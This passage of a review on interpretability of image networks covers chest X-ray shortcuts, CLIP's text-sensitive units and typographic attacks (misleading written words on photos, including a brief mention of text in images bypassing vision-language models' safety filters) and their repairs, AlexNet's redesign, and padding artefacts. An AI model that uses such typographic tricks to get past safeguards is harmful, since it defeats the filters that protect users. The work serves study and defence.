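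where *r* is an ordinary correlation between two rankings, T is the tested network, S the sex network and B the balanced one. With *r*_TS = 0.8, *r*_TB = 0.5 and *r*_SB = 0.4, it is 0.6/0.79 = 0.76. The tested network then looks in the same places as the sex network to an extent that the effusion task does not explain.

On the chest X-rays, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the team divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added more women without effusions and more men with effusions. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict sex from the ResNet-50's last layer about equally well whether the training data linked sex to effusion (AUC 0.924) or not (0.909). Yet the network's worst-group accuracy was much lower when the training data contained the link.

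OSCAR was less successful at finding something to correct. The regions contributing to the correlation covered most of the chest, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of these regions, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another. On celebrity photographs, where the cues for gender were mostly in the lower face, the same correction raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% in the first network. OSCAR also requires users to suspect that the classifier relies on sex and to have sex labels, and anyone with those labels can already detect a problem by measuring worst-group accuracy.

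A sparse autoencoder can suggest cues without such a list. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used one to identify misleading concepts automatically in a network trained on CheXpert, the collection of chest X-rays that OSCAR also used. They then trained the network to stop relying on those concepts by adding a penalty to its loss:

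*L* = *R* + λ E[ν²].

Here *R* is the ordinary loss, ν measures how much a concept contributes to the network's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a score is 3*d* + *p*, where *d* responds to a drain and *p* to trapped air, removing *d* changes the score by 3*d*, so the penalty is proportional to 9*d*². Training can lower the penalty by reducing the coefficient 3, and the network can still represent the drain. Fel and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy reached its maximum in a test where the training data contained a misleading cue. This shows that the correction can work on a known fault, but not whether the autoencoder would have helped a hospital find an unknown one.

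### Explaining a drop and foretelling one

Both studies inspected networks only after testing at other hospitals, which matters when judging what inspection contributed. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia networks at other sites, then studied how well networks recognise hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues measured the drop in performance, then made heatmaps to explain it. By editing X-rays, they confirmed predictions based on the heatmaps, but those predictions concerned the altered images, not performance at an untested hospital.

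The experiment with different pneumonia rates comes closer to a forecast, because the researchers expected an imbalance to make the networks fail elsewhere, and they did. The researchers based this prediction on patient counts and did not need to look inside a network. Badgeley's matched test sets give reason to expect a failure wherever the scanner is no longer correlated with the diagnosis, but the study did not test the network in such a place. The warning about chest drains is also a forecast, based on knowledge of how doctors treat patients.

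Checking the training X-rays can also reveal problems early. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If one of them can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it, a classifier trained on that collection could learn the same shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) provides a free tool that flags X-rays in large collections for people to review before training.

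Testing at a second hospital would have been enough to show that the COVID-19 networks were unreliable. For the pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai, the result would have depended on which hospital was chosen. Its AUC fell significantly at the NIH, but the smaller fall in Indiana could have been due to chance, partly because Indiana had so few cases. Testing at a second hospital would probably not have revealed that a network relied on chest drains.

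An engineer cannot tell what to repair from a drop in AUC alone, even a clear one. An AUC of 0.76 could come from unfamiliar scanners, different patients or metal markers, and each needs a different correction. Once DeGrave and colleagues had traced the problem to how the X-rays were collected, they could recommend taking and processing X-rays of both groups in the same way, and training networks to grade visible signs of disease instead of predicting a test result.

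## CLIP units that respond to written words, and the errors they foretold

Researchers in the chest X-ray studies measured a failure first and then looked inside their networks. In two other projects, one at Google and one at OpenAI, researchers first studied a network's internal activity, then used it to predict which pictures the network would mislabel and which wrong labels it would give. A classifier that errs at random among 1,000 labels will rarely pick the predicted one, so a correct prediction is hard to attribute to luck.

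### Making a picture that activates a unit

Both projects used feature visualisation, which constructs a picture that makes a unit as active as possible. (Deconvolution pictures, in contrast, trace a unit's activity on a real photograph back to the pixels.)

1. Start from random noise.
2. Run the picture through the network and record the unit's activity *u*.
3. Compute the gradient ∇*u*, the rate at which *u* rises as each pixel gets brighter.
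4. Change the picture *x* slightly in that direction: *x* ← *x* + η∇*u*(*x*), where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

If a unit is just the vertical-edge filter described earlier, with weights of −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, the gradient equals the weights. Each step therefore darkens the left column and brightens the right one until they are black and white, producing a picture of a vertical edge. The middle column keeps its noise because it has no effect on the unit.

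In a deep network, noise and fine patterns can fill the picture, so engineers add constraints that make it look more natural. They can penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these movements build up.

### A baseball on a grey whale

Networks mostly use units in combination, so pictures of single units give a limited view. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made pictures of common combinations in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

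1. Run a million training photographs through the network. For each one, record the activity of all the units in a layer at one random position.
2. Place these lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Use feature visualisation to make a picture for each average.
5. Estimate from the gradient which label each average supports most, and write it on the cell.

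In step 4, the method looks for a picture whose activity *h* makes this quantity large:

(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ,

where *v* is the cell's average and *n* sets how much the mix of units matters. Suppose *v* is (1, 1). The activities (3, 3) and (6, 0) both give *h* · *v* = 6, but with *n* = 2 the whole expression is 6 for the first and 3 for the second, which uses only one of the two units.

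The team then compared the parts of the atlas that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark". One of the shark pictures resembled a baseball, and its cell supported the label "baseball" even more strongly. The same combination of units apparently responded to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale would produce the label "great white shark", and it did. With a larger baseball, the label changed to "baseball".

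Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the team chose the best corner and size for each. The team also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the label did not change simply because the patch covered the original object.

These rates cover only the patches the team chose to show. The team acknowledges that not every comparison between labels yields a working patch, and it tried only one network. Readers would also need to know how many guesses failed before they could judge how well an atlas predicts errors.

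Carter (2019), on Google's research blog, calls the baseball link a shortcut, but it doesn't fit the usual definition because baseballs presumably don't appear alongside sharks in the training photographs. A better example is that adding noodles to a frying pan pushed the network towards "wok", probably because the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. An ordinary test set could include pans of noodles but is unlikely to include a whale with a baseball.

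### Units for a thing and its name

The OpenAI project studied CLIP, the model that represented garbage trucks as similar because of a logo. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined units near the end of CLIP's image-processing part. For each unit, they looked at feature visualisations, the photographs that activated it most, and its response to pictures of printed English words.

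One CLIP unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". A face unit in InceptionV1 responded to photographs but hardly at all to drawings or text. Another CLIP unit responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. A unit for waste containers responded to "trash" and "garbage". The team could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 units, and another 18% seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

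If a unit responds equally to a thing and its written name, later layers cannot use that unit to tell them apart. Suppose a photo of a dog gives the dog unit an activity of 3 and the piggy-bank unit 0, and the classifier picks the label whose unit is more active. Writing "$$$" across the photo might raise the piggy-bank unit to 4. The classifier would then pick "piggy bank", even though the dog unit is still at 3.

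CLIP can classify pictures without further training. An engineer writes the possible labels as phrases, and CLIP picks the phrase whose representation best matches the picture's. In the best-known example, the team stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and CLIP labelled it an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident with the note than without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* also describes a poodle that CLIP took for a piggy bank because of dollar signs in the picture.

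To measure how often this happens, Goh and colleagues printed words at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran a simple classifier on CLIP's activity. Without the words, the classifier had labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The table gives four of the texts they tried.

| Text | Intended wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
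| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

### Did the units come before the error?

The words "trash", "meow" and "$$$" are better evidence than the apple that looking at units can predict an error, because Goh and colleagues found them by looking through CLIP's units for ones that seemed sensitive to text. They found "iPod", the word on the apple, along with "pizza", "shark" and several others, by searching ImageNet's class names for short ones that caused errors. Anyone who can run the classifier could do that search without looking inside it.

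The origin of the general idea is less clear. The article presents the attacks as prompted by the units' strong reactions to text. Its list of author contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify pictures. The team could have discovered this from the units or from CLIP's answers alone.

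The texts "trash", "meow" and "$$$", however, came from inspecting the units before testing. The search could not have found them, because none of the three is an ImageNet class name. Inspection did not show how often each text would work, and the success rates ranged from 36% to 95%. These rates don't show which way of finding texts is better, because the search kept only names that were already effective.

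### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, object that a picture made by optimisation may not show how a unit responds to photographs. To prove the point, they built units whose pictures are deliberately wrong. Let *F* be the activity of a unit that responds to feathers and *D* that of one that responds to doughnuts. A small classifier *E* gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. They combined these into a new unit *A*:

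*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

The constant *k* is very large. For a photograph, *B* is 0 and *A* equals *F*, so the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*, so the picture shows a doughnut. The researchers altered the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

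A second experiment matters more in practice because it used an unaltered InceptionV1, and few engineers would sabotage their own network, although a company might do it to pass an audit. Geirhos and colleagues generated a picture for each class label and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic pictures' similarity to photographs of their class stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A picture generated for "cat" therefore seems to reach its high score largely through different processing from a photograph of a cat.

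They also prove that feature visualisation cannot be guaranteed to work for neural networks in general. Even a perfect visualisation shows only which input activates a unit most, and two units can peak at the same input but differ almost everywhere else. Suppose the input is a single brightness *x* between 0 and 1. The functions *x*⁸ and 1 − (1 − *x*)⁸ are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at 0.5 the first is 0.004 and the second is 0.996. The proof does not show how often visualisations mislead in practice.

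Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network if engineers combine it with real photographs and don't treat it as confirmation. The two earlier projects largely meet this standard. Carter and colleagues started from the network's activity on real photographs, then pasted a photographed baseball onto a photograph of a whale. Goh and colleagues also used photographs and printed words to interpret the units. Once an edited photograph gets the predicted label, it no longer matters whether the visualisation that suggested the edit was accurate. The objection is more serious when an engineer sees nothing suspicious in the visualisations and concludes that the network is sound.

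### Switching off the heads that carry text

Removing five text-sensitive feature maps stopped CLIP's errors with the truck logo. More recent repairs apply to versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, where parts called attention heads pass information between patches of the picture. Each head assigns weights to the patches and adds a weighted mix of their contents to a summary token, which CLIP uses to represent the whole picture.

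In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry written text into the summary token. They printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to image patches went to the patches with text. If a head gives a weight of 0.3 to patches with text, 0.2 to the other patches and 0.5 to the summary token, its share is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

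They then switched off heads one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point or ten heads in a row brought no improvement. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head also reacted to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures, similar to the tag on the horse photographs.

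The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for five sizes of CLIP. It includes a simpler remedy, which uses a separate detector to find text and then blurs that text before CLIP processes the picture.

| Model | Heads off | Misleading words, no repair | Misleading words, heads off | Misleading words, text blurred | No added words, no repair | No added words, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
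| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Switching off the heads lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point here, though ViT-L lost 1.7 points on photographs of aircraft. Accuracy at recognising words fell by between 8 and 30 points, so a model repaired this way is a poor choice for any task that involves signs or labels.

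Blurring the text worked better than switching off the heads in all five models and changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so most of these errors could be corrected without finding the heads. But blurring requires running a text detector on every picture, while the heads only have to be switched off once.

The same repair also worked on a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading words to the images lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

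In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use no labelled pictures to find the heads that carry text. They break each head's output into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and measure how similar the photographs that activate each feature are to each other. The photographs that activate a "mallard" feature all show similar ducks, but those that activate a text feature may share only the writing in them, so low similarity suggests that a head carries text.

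In one version of the repair, they suppress a head only when it is unusually active, which means that

(φ − μ)/σ > θ.

Here φ is the size of the head's contribution to the summary token, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on pictures without text, and θ is a threshold. With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, a contribution of 3 switches the head off and a contribution of 2.5 leaves it on.

The table gives averages over five CLIP models. The last three columns are collections of photographs with misleading handwritten notes.

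| | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads always off | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, off only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

Keeping the heads off led to an average loss of one point, but the loss in ViT-bigG was as high as 2.9 points. Suppressing them only when they were unusually active reduced that loss to 0.4 points. The improvement is largest on the Disentangling collection, but that collection has only 180 pictures and PAINT only 110, compared with 1,000 in RTA-100.

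### Do newer models still make the error?

Five years after the apple experiment, widely available versions of CLIP still make the same kind of error. Without a fix, the models that Liu and colleagues tested named the right object in only about half of the photographs with misleading notes.

The evidence is more limited for vision-language models. Hufe and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which text inside a picture misled these models and sometimes bypassed their safety filters. They also warn that their repair may not work on these models, because many of them use information from the individual patches as well as the summary token, so the text can still affect them through the patches.

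Newer chat models have replaced many of those in the studies, so the results do not show how often current models would call the apple an iPod. A chat model can also answer that it sees an apple with a note on it, which a classifier choosing between "apple" and "iPod" cannot do.

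## Redesigning AlexNet's first layer after looking at its filters

AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the five best guesses, was 16.4%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Nobody could say clearly why it worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without such an explanation, designing better networks was reduced to trial and error. They made pictures of what AlexNet's units responded to, changed several hyperparameters to remove the faults they saw, and got a more accurate network.

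### From one activation back to the pixels

After filtering, AlexNet uses a rectifier to set negative values in the feature map to zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small region, which shrinks the map.

Zeiler and Fergus reversed these operations with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It reuses the classifier's own filters and needs no training.

1. Run a photograph through the classifier. At every pooling step, record which position held the largest value. These records are the switches.
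2. Choose one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which are the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally. In effect, this stamps a copy of the filter, multiplied by the value, at each position.
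6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

Applying a filter with the weights −1 and +1 to a row of five pixels, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Max pooling over pairs then gives 1, 0, and a switch records that the 1 came from the second position. To trace the 1 back to the pixels, the deconvnet uses the switch to restore 0, 1, 0, 0, then places the filter's weights at the position of the 1, which gives 0, −1, 1, 0, 0. The result is a dark pixel beside a light one, where the edge was in the original row.

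According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the deconvnet differs from a gradient calculation only at the rectifier. The gradient calculation blocks any signal that reaches a unit that was inactive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet blocks any signal that is negative in the backward pass. Guided backpropagation, which produced very similar heatmaps for faulty and normal X-ray networks, blocks both kinds of signal.

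*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that deconvnets and guided backpropagation mostly recover parts of the input image, whatever the class. A sharp picture is therefore weak evidence about how the network chooses a label. This matters less for the first layer, because its filters can be viewed without a deconvnet. Each filter has one weight per pixel and colour channel, so its weights can be displayed as a small colour picture.

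### Four symptoms and four remedies

| What the pictures showed | Remedy |
|---|---|
| First-layer filters for very fine and very broad patterns, few in between | Filters of 7 by 7 pixels in place of 11 by 11 |
| Aliasing in the second layer | Stride of 2 in the first layer in place of 4 |
| A few first-layer filters dominating the rest during training | A cap on the size of each filter's weights |
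| Upper layers that took shape only after 40 to 50 epochs | Training until those layers had settled |

The first two faults were AlexNet's. The other two appeared while Zeiler and Fergus were training their own version.

Aliasing is the false pattern that appears when a network samples a fine pattern too sparsely. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. Suppose a picture has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. With a stride of 4, the filter lands on pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which are at points 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the pattern. The filter takes 20 pixels to return to the same point, so the feature map contains broad stripes that are not in the picture. With a stride of 2, the samples are close enough to preserve the true spacing.

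A network could learn to blur away fine stripes before it samples them. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that a trained classifier could do this but still let aliasing through in its intermediate layers.

The cap concerns the weights, not the filter's width. Whenever the root mean square of a filter's weights exceeded 0.1, training scaled the whole filter back:

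*w* ← *w* × 0.1 / √(mean of *w*²).

A filter with a root mean square of 0.4 thus has all its weights divided by 4, which keeps its pattern but weakens its response.

For the last symptom, Zeiler and Fergus visualized a sample of feature maps at eight points during training. The lower layers settled within a few epochs (passes through the training images). They trained the network for 70 epochs, which took 12 days on one GPU. The case for visualization is weakest here, because a plot of validation error also shows whether more training helps, and they did not report the error of a network trained for fewer epochs.

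The redesigned first layer had fewer "dead" filters, which show no pattern at all. But dead filters don't always call for a change in filter width or stride. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) suggest that they may come from a high learning rate or poor starting weights.

### Did the pictures find the right changes?

The table gives the errors of single networks on ImageNet's validation pictures. Top-1 error counts only the best guess.

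| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned, with wider middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The fall from 40.5% to 38.4% doesn't show how much either remedy helped on its own, because filter width and stride changed together. The new network also restored some connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet's designers had left out when they split it across two GPUs, and it raised the second layer's stride from 1 to 2. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, also used a second-layer stride of 2 in a similar network to keep computation time reasonable.

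He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, ruled out one of these explanations by rebuilding both networks under identical conditions, with no GPU split in either. The redesigned network still had the lower top-1 error, 36.0% against 37.6%, and needed only slightly more computation. So most of the gain seems to come from the first two layers.

It is harder to tell whether the benefit came from less aliasing, because a smaller stride also gives a finer feature map. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) separates the two effects in a later network, tested partly on heavily shrunken pictures. Blurring before the first layer, which reduces aliasing but leaves the map coarse, raised accuracy from 75.27% to 76.96%. Reducing the stride from 2 to 1 raised it to 77.86%, so aliasing could account for about two thirds of the benefit.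 But in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), blurring at the first layer of a network trained on ImageNet lowered accuracy. The paper's explanation is that 7 by 7 filters can already learn to blur. AlexNet's 11 by 11 filters could have learned this too, so the aliasing in the pictures may have harmed AlexNet less than it seemed to.

Larger maps in the deeper layers are another possible cause, though this explanation fits the redesign poorly. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) changed one setting at a time in a copy of AlexNet and found that larger input pictures help mostly because they enlarge the deeper maps, not because they show more detail. But the redesign halved the first layer's stride and doubled the second's, so the maps from the third layer on stayed about the same size.

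The last row of the table gives more reason to doubt that pictures are needed. Zeiler and Fergus increased the number of feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5 to 512, 1,024 and 512, which no picture had suggested, and top-1 error fell by a further 0.9 points. Widening layers generally helps. When Mishkin and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their copy of AlexNet, accuracy on small images rose from 47.1% to 53.3%.

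He and Sun also improved accuracy, by much more, without looking at any features. They started from a network that already had 7 by 7 first-layer filters with a stride of 2, and swapped a few layers at a time while keeping the amount of computation roughly constant. For example, two layers of 2 by 2 filters take 8/9 as much computation as one layer of 3 by 3 filters. Top-1 error fell from 37.4% to 32.2%, mostly because the network got deeper. They trained more than a dozen designs. Zeiler and Fergus don't report how many they tried, so it is unclear how many trials they saved by looking at features.

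Adding depth soon improved accuracy more than redesigning the first layer. Zeiler's entry, submitted as Clarifai, won the 2013 competition with a top-5 error of 11.7%. A year later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reported 6.8% by combining two much deeper networks.

### Covering the dog's face

Zeiler and Fergus also used an occlusion test to find out whether the network relied on the object or its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the whole photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. The more the correct label's probability fell, the more the network's answer depended on the covered region.

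They published three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network predicted "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and not the ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in layer 5 responded to writing on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most. In a photograph of people and a dog, the strongest layer 5 map responded to the faces, but the prediction depended on the dog.

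Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates the object and does not just use the surrounding scene. Three photographs are weak evidence for that, and their own deconvnet pictures give a reason to doubt it. The photograph patches that most activated one layer-5 feature map seemed to have nothing in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the map responded to grass in the background. The network therefore represented grass, but they don't report covering the grass to test whether any answer relied on it.

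The grey square can itself mislead the network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of a picture pushes predictions towards unrelated classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a ResNet-50 labelled a partly masked flatworm "crossword puzzle", presumably because the masked squares looked like one. When the researchers dropped the patches from a vision transformer's input instead of painting over them, its prediction stayed the same or changed to a reasonable alternative. The "tennis ball" prediction is easier to trust than "crossword puzzle" because the picture did contain a ball.

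### Later networks changed after inspection

Vision transformers, which represent each patch of a picture as a list of numbers called a token, provide the clearest recent case apart from artefacts caused by padding at a picture's edges. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) traces stray marks in pictures of the networks' attention to tokens with unusually large values. These tokens appeared where a patch looked much like its neighbours, and they held less information about their own patch than other tokens did. The proposed explanation was that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture. The remedy was to retrain the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, for storage.

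As with AlexNet, later work has questioned whether the remedy addresses the cause. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the large values by editing the activity of the neurons that create them, without retraining the model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the original claims on other architectures, including the claim that the problem arises in models with more than 300 million parameters.

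A newer network had a problem similar to the dominating filter. According to *BenthicDINO* (2026), training the convolutional network ConvNeXt on pictures with parts hidden left some feature maps dead and others saturated. Its second version, ConvNeXt V2, adds a step that measures each map's overall activity and rescales the map relative to the others. This step also makes dead maps active again, whereas the 2013 cap only restrained filters that were too strong.

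Large strides have also returned. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Satellite Image Classification in Remote Sensing* (2024) describes ConvNeXt's first layer as dividing the image into non-overlapping patches, so its stride equals its filter size. The 2013 redesign suited AlexNet, so it should not be treated as a general rule.

### Letting a program choose the settings

Engineers can also leave hyperparameters to a search program, which trains many networks and uses their scores to choose the next settings to try. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such methods on a small language model, not a vision network. Each method had 24 hours on one GPU, with five minutes per trial. Networks were scored in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the starting settings gave about 0.991.

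| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Random choice among 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Language model (Qwen, 27B) choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 4.6) editing the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical statistical search | 0.9768 |
| Classical search (CMA-ES) advised by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE needed about 317 trials. At 12 days each, as in 2013, they would take more than ten years on one GPU, so it made sense to narrow the choice by looking at the filters. That argument is weaker when trials are faster. Mishkin and colleagues found that network designs ranked in the same order when trained on images 128 pixels wide as when trained on full-sized ones, and they could train a copy of AlexNet on the smaller images in a day.

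*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that a classical search can only choose among options that someone has listed. Such a search could have found 7 by 7 filters and a stride of 2 without any pictures, but it would not have tried a cap on the weights or a register token unless an engineer had thought of it first. A language model that edits the code is not limited to listed options. The models that Ferreira and colleagues tested worked from the code and earlier results, without pictures of the network's features, so the experiment does not show whether pictures would have helped.

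## A traffic-light detector with a blind spot

Zeiler and Fergus found a better filter width and stride by looking at pictures of AlexNet's filters. Feature maps have also exposed a fault in how convolutional networks treat the border of a picture, which affected a publicly available model that finds traffic lights in road scenes. The model found a small but clearly visible traffic light in one frame of a drive and missed it completely in the next, although the car's movement had only shifted the scene slightly up or down.

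This was surprising because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so a small shift should make little difference. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced the error to the zeros the network adds around its feature maps.

The model is a detector, so it draws boxes around objects as well as naming them. To find small objects, it uses the 512 feature maps of its 11th convolutional layer. At each position in a 45-by-80 grid, it computes a box, a score for "traffic light" and a score for "background".

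### Lines that match nothing in the road

The team first averaged each feature map over all the test scenes. One filter responded mainly to the top half of the scenes and another mainly to the street. But the averages also contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes, and the same lines appeared in the maps of individual scenes.

To isolate the lines, the team gave the network an image in which every pixel was zero, so any pattern in the feature maps had to come from the network itself. The first layer's average map was uniform. The second layer's was uniform except for a rim one pixel wide, which was weaker than the interior on the left side and stronger on the other three. The rim got thicker in later layers, and from about the eighth layer the lines spread inwards.

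The rim comes from zero padding. A 3 by 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the edge of the image, so most networks surround each layer's input with zeros. Without padding, each such layer would make the map two pixels narrower.

The zeros had no effect in the first layer because the blank picture was also zero. But each filter adds a constant to its sum, so the next layer's input was no longer zero. If that input is 2 everywhere, a padded row is 0, 2, 2, 2, 0. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and +1 gives 2, 0, −2, and the rectifier turns the −2 into 0. The output now has an edge on the left that isn't in the picture, and the next layer's filters carry it further inwards.

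In a band near the top of the picture, the lines raised the traffic-light detector's background score and lowered its traffic-light score. One road scene had a clearly visible light in this band, but the detector gave the light a score of only 7%. When the team shifted the picture up or down so that the light left the band, the detector found it with a high score.

Shifting a whole scene moves everything else along with the traffic light, so the team also recorded the detector's scores on test pictures that each contained one traffic light in a different position. The detector failed exactly when the light was in the band. This is stronger evidence than the single road scene because it covers the whole picture and links the errors to the location of the lines.

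### Why 225 pixels can be better than 224

The rim differed from side to side partly because networks often use the padding on only one side in layers with a stride of 2.

Suppose a row of six pixels, *a* to *f*, has a zero at each end. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers 0*ab*, then *bcd*, then *def*, and never reaches the zero on the right. If the row has a seventh pixel, *g*, the filter also covers *fg*0, so it uses both zeros.

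In general, a layer uses its padding evenly if

*h*ᵢₙ = *s*(*h*ₒᵤₜ − 1) + *k* − 2*p*,

where *h*ᵢₙ and *h*ₒᵤₜ are the widths of its input and output, *s* is the stride, *k* the filter width and *p* the padding on each side. With *k* = 3, *s* = 2 and *p* = 1, the right-hand side is 2*h*ₒᵤₜ − 1, so the input width must be odd.

An input 224 pixels wide becomes 226 with padding. The filter makes 112 stops, the last of which covers pixels 223 to 225, so pixel 226 goes unused. An input of 225 becomes 227, and the last of 113 stops covers pixels 225 to 227.

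ResNets and MobileNets halve the width five times. Alsallakh and colleagues show on their slides how the widths develop for the first four, and the formula gives the fifth:

| Input | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 112 | 56 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 225 | 113 | 57 | 29 | 15 | 8 |

With 224, the input width is even at all five layers, so the padding is uneven every time. With 225, it is odd every time. Working backwards from the final width *h*₅ gives an input width of 32(*h*₅ − 1) + 1, so the input must be 32*a* + 1 pixels wide, such as 193, 225 or 257. (A ResNet's first layer has filters 7 pixels wide and a padding of 3, but *k* − 2*p* is still 1.)

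The right image size depends on the network. VGG networks halve their maps by pooling 2 by 2 squares without padding, so the size should be a multiple of 32. A size of 224 works, and it has been the usual size for ImageNet pictures since AlexNet.

Uneven padding also affects what a network learns. When a network trains on 224-pixel images, its filters repeatedly cover padding zeros at the top and left but not at the bottom and right. When the team averaged the filters of each layer in three ResNets, several averages next to the halving layers were clearly lopsided. Training at 225 pixels made them much more symmetrical.

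### What the repairs achieved

For the traffic-light detector, the team replaced zero padding with mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the nearest pixels, so a row *abc* becomes *aabcc*. This gives border pixels more influence. With zero padding, a 3 by 3 filter covers a corner pixel in four positions and a pixel away from the border in nine, but with mirror padding every pixel counts nine times.

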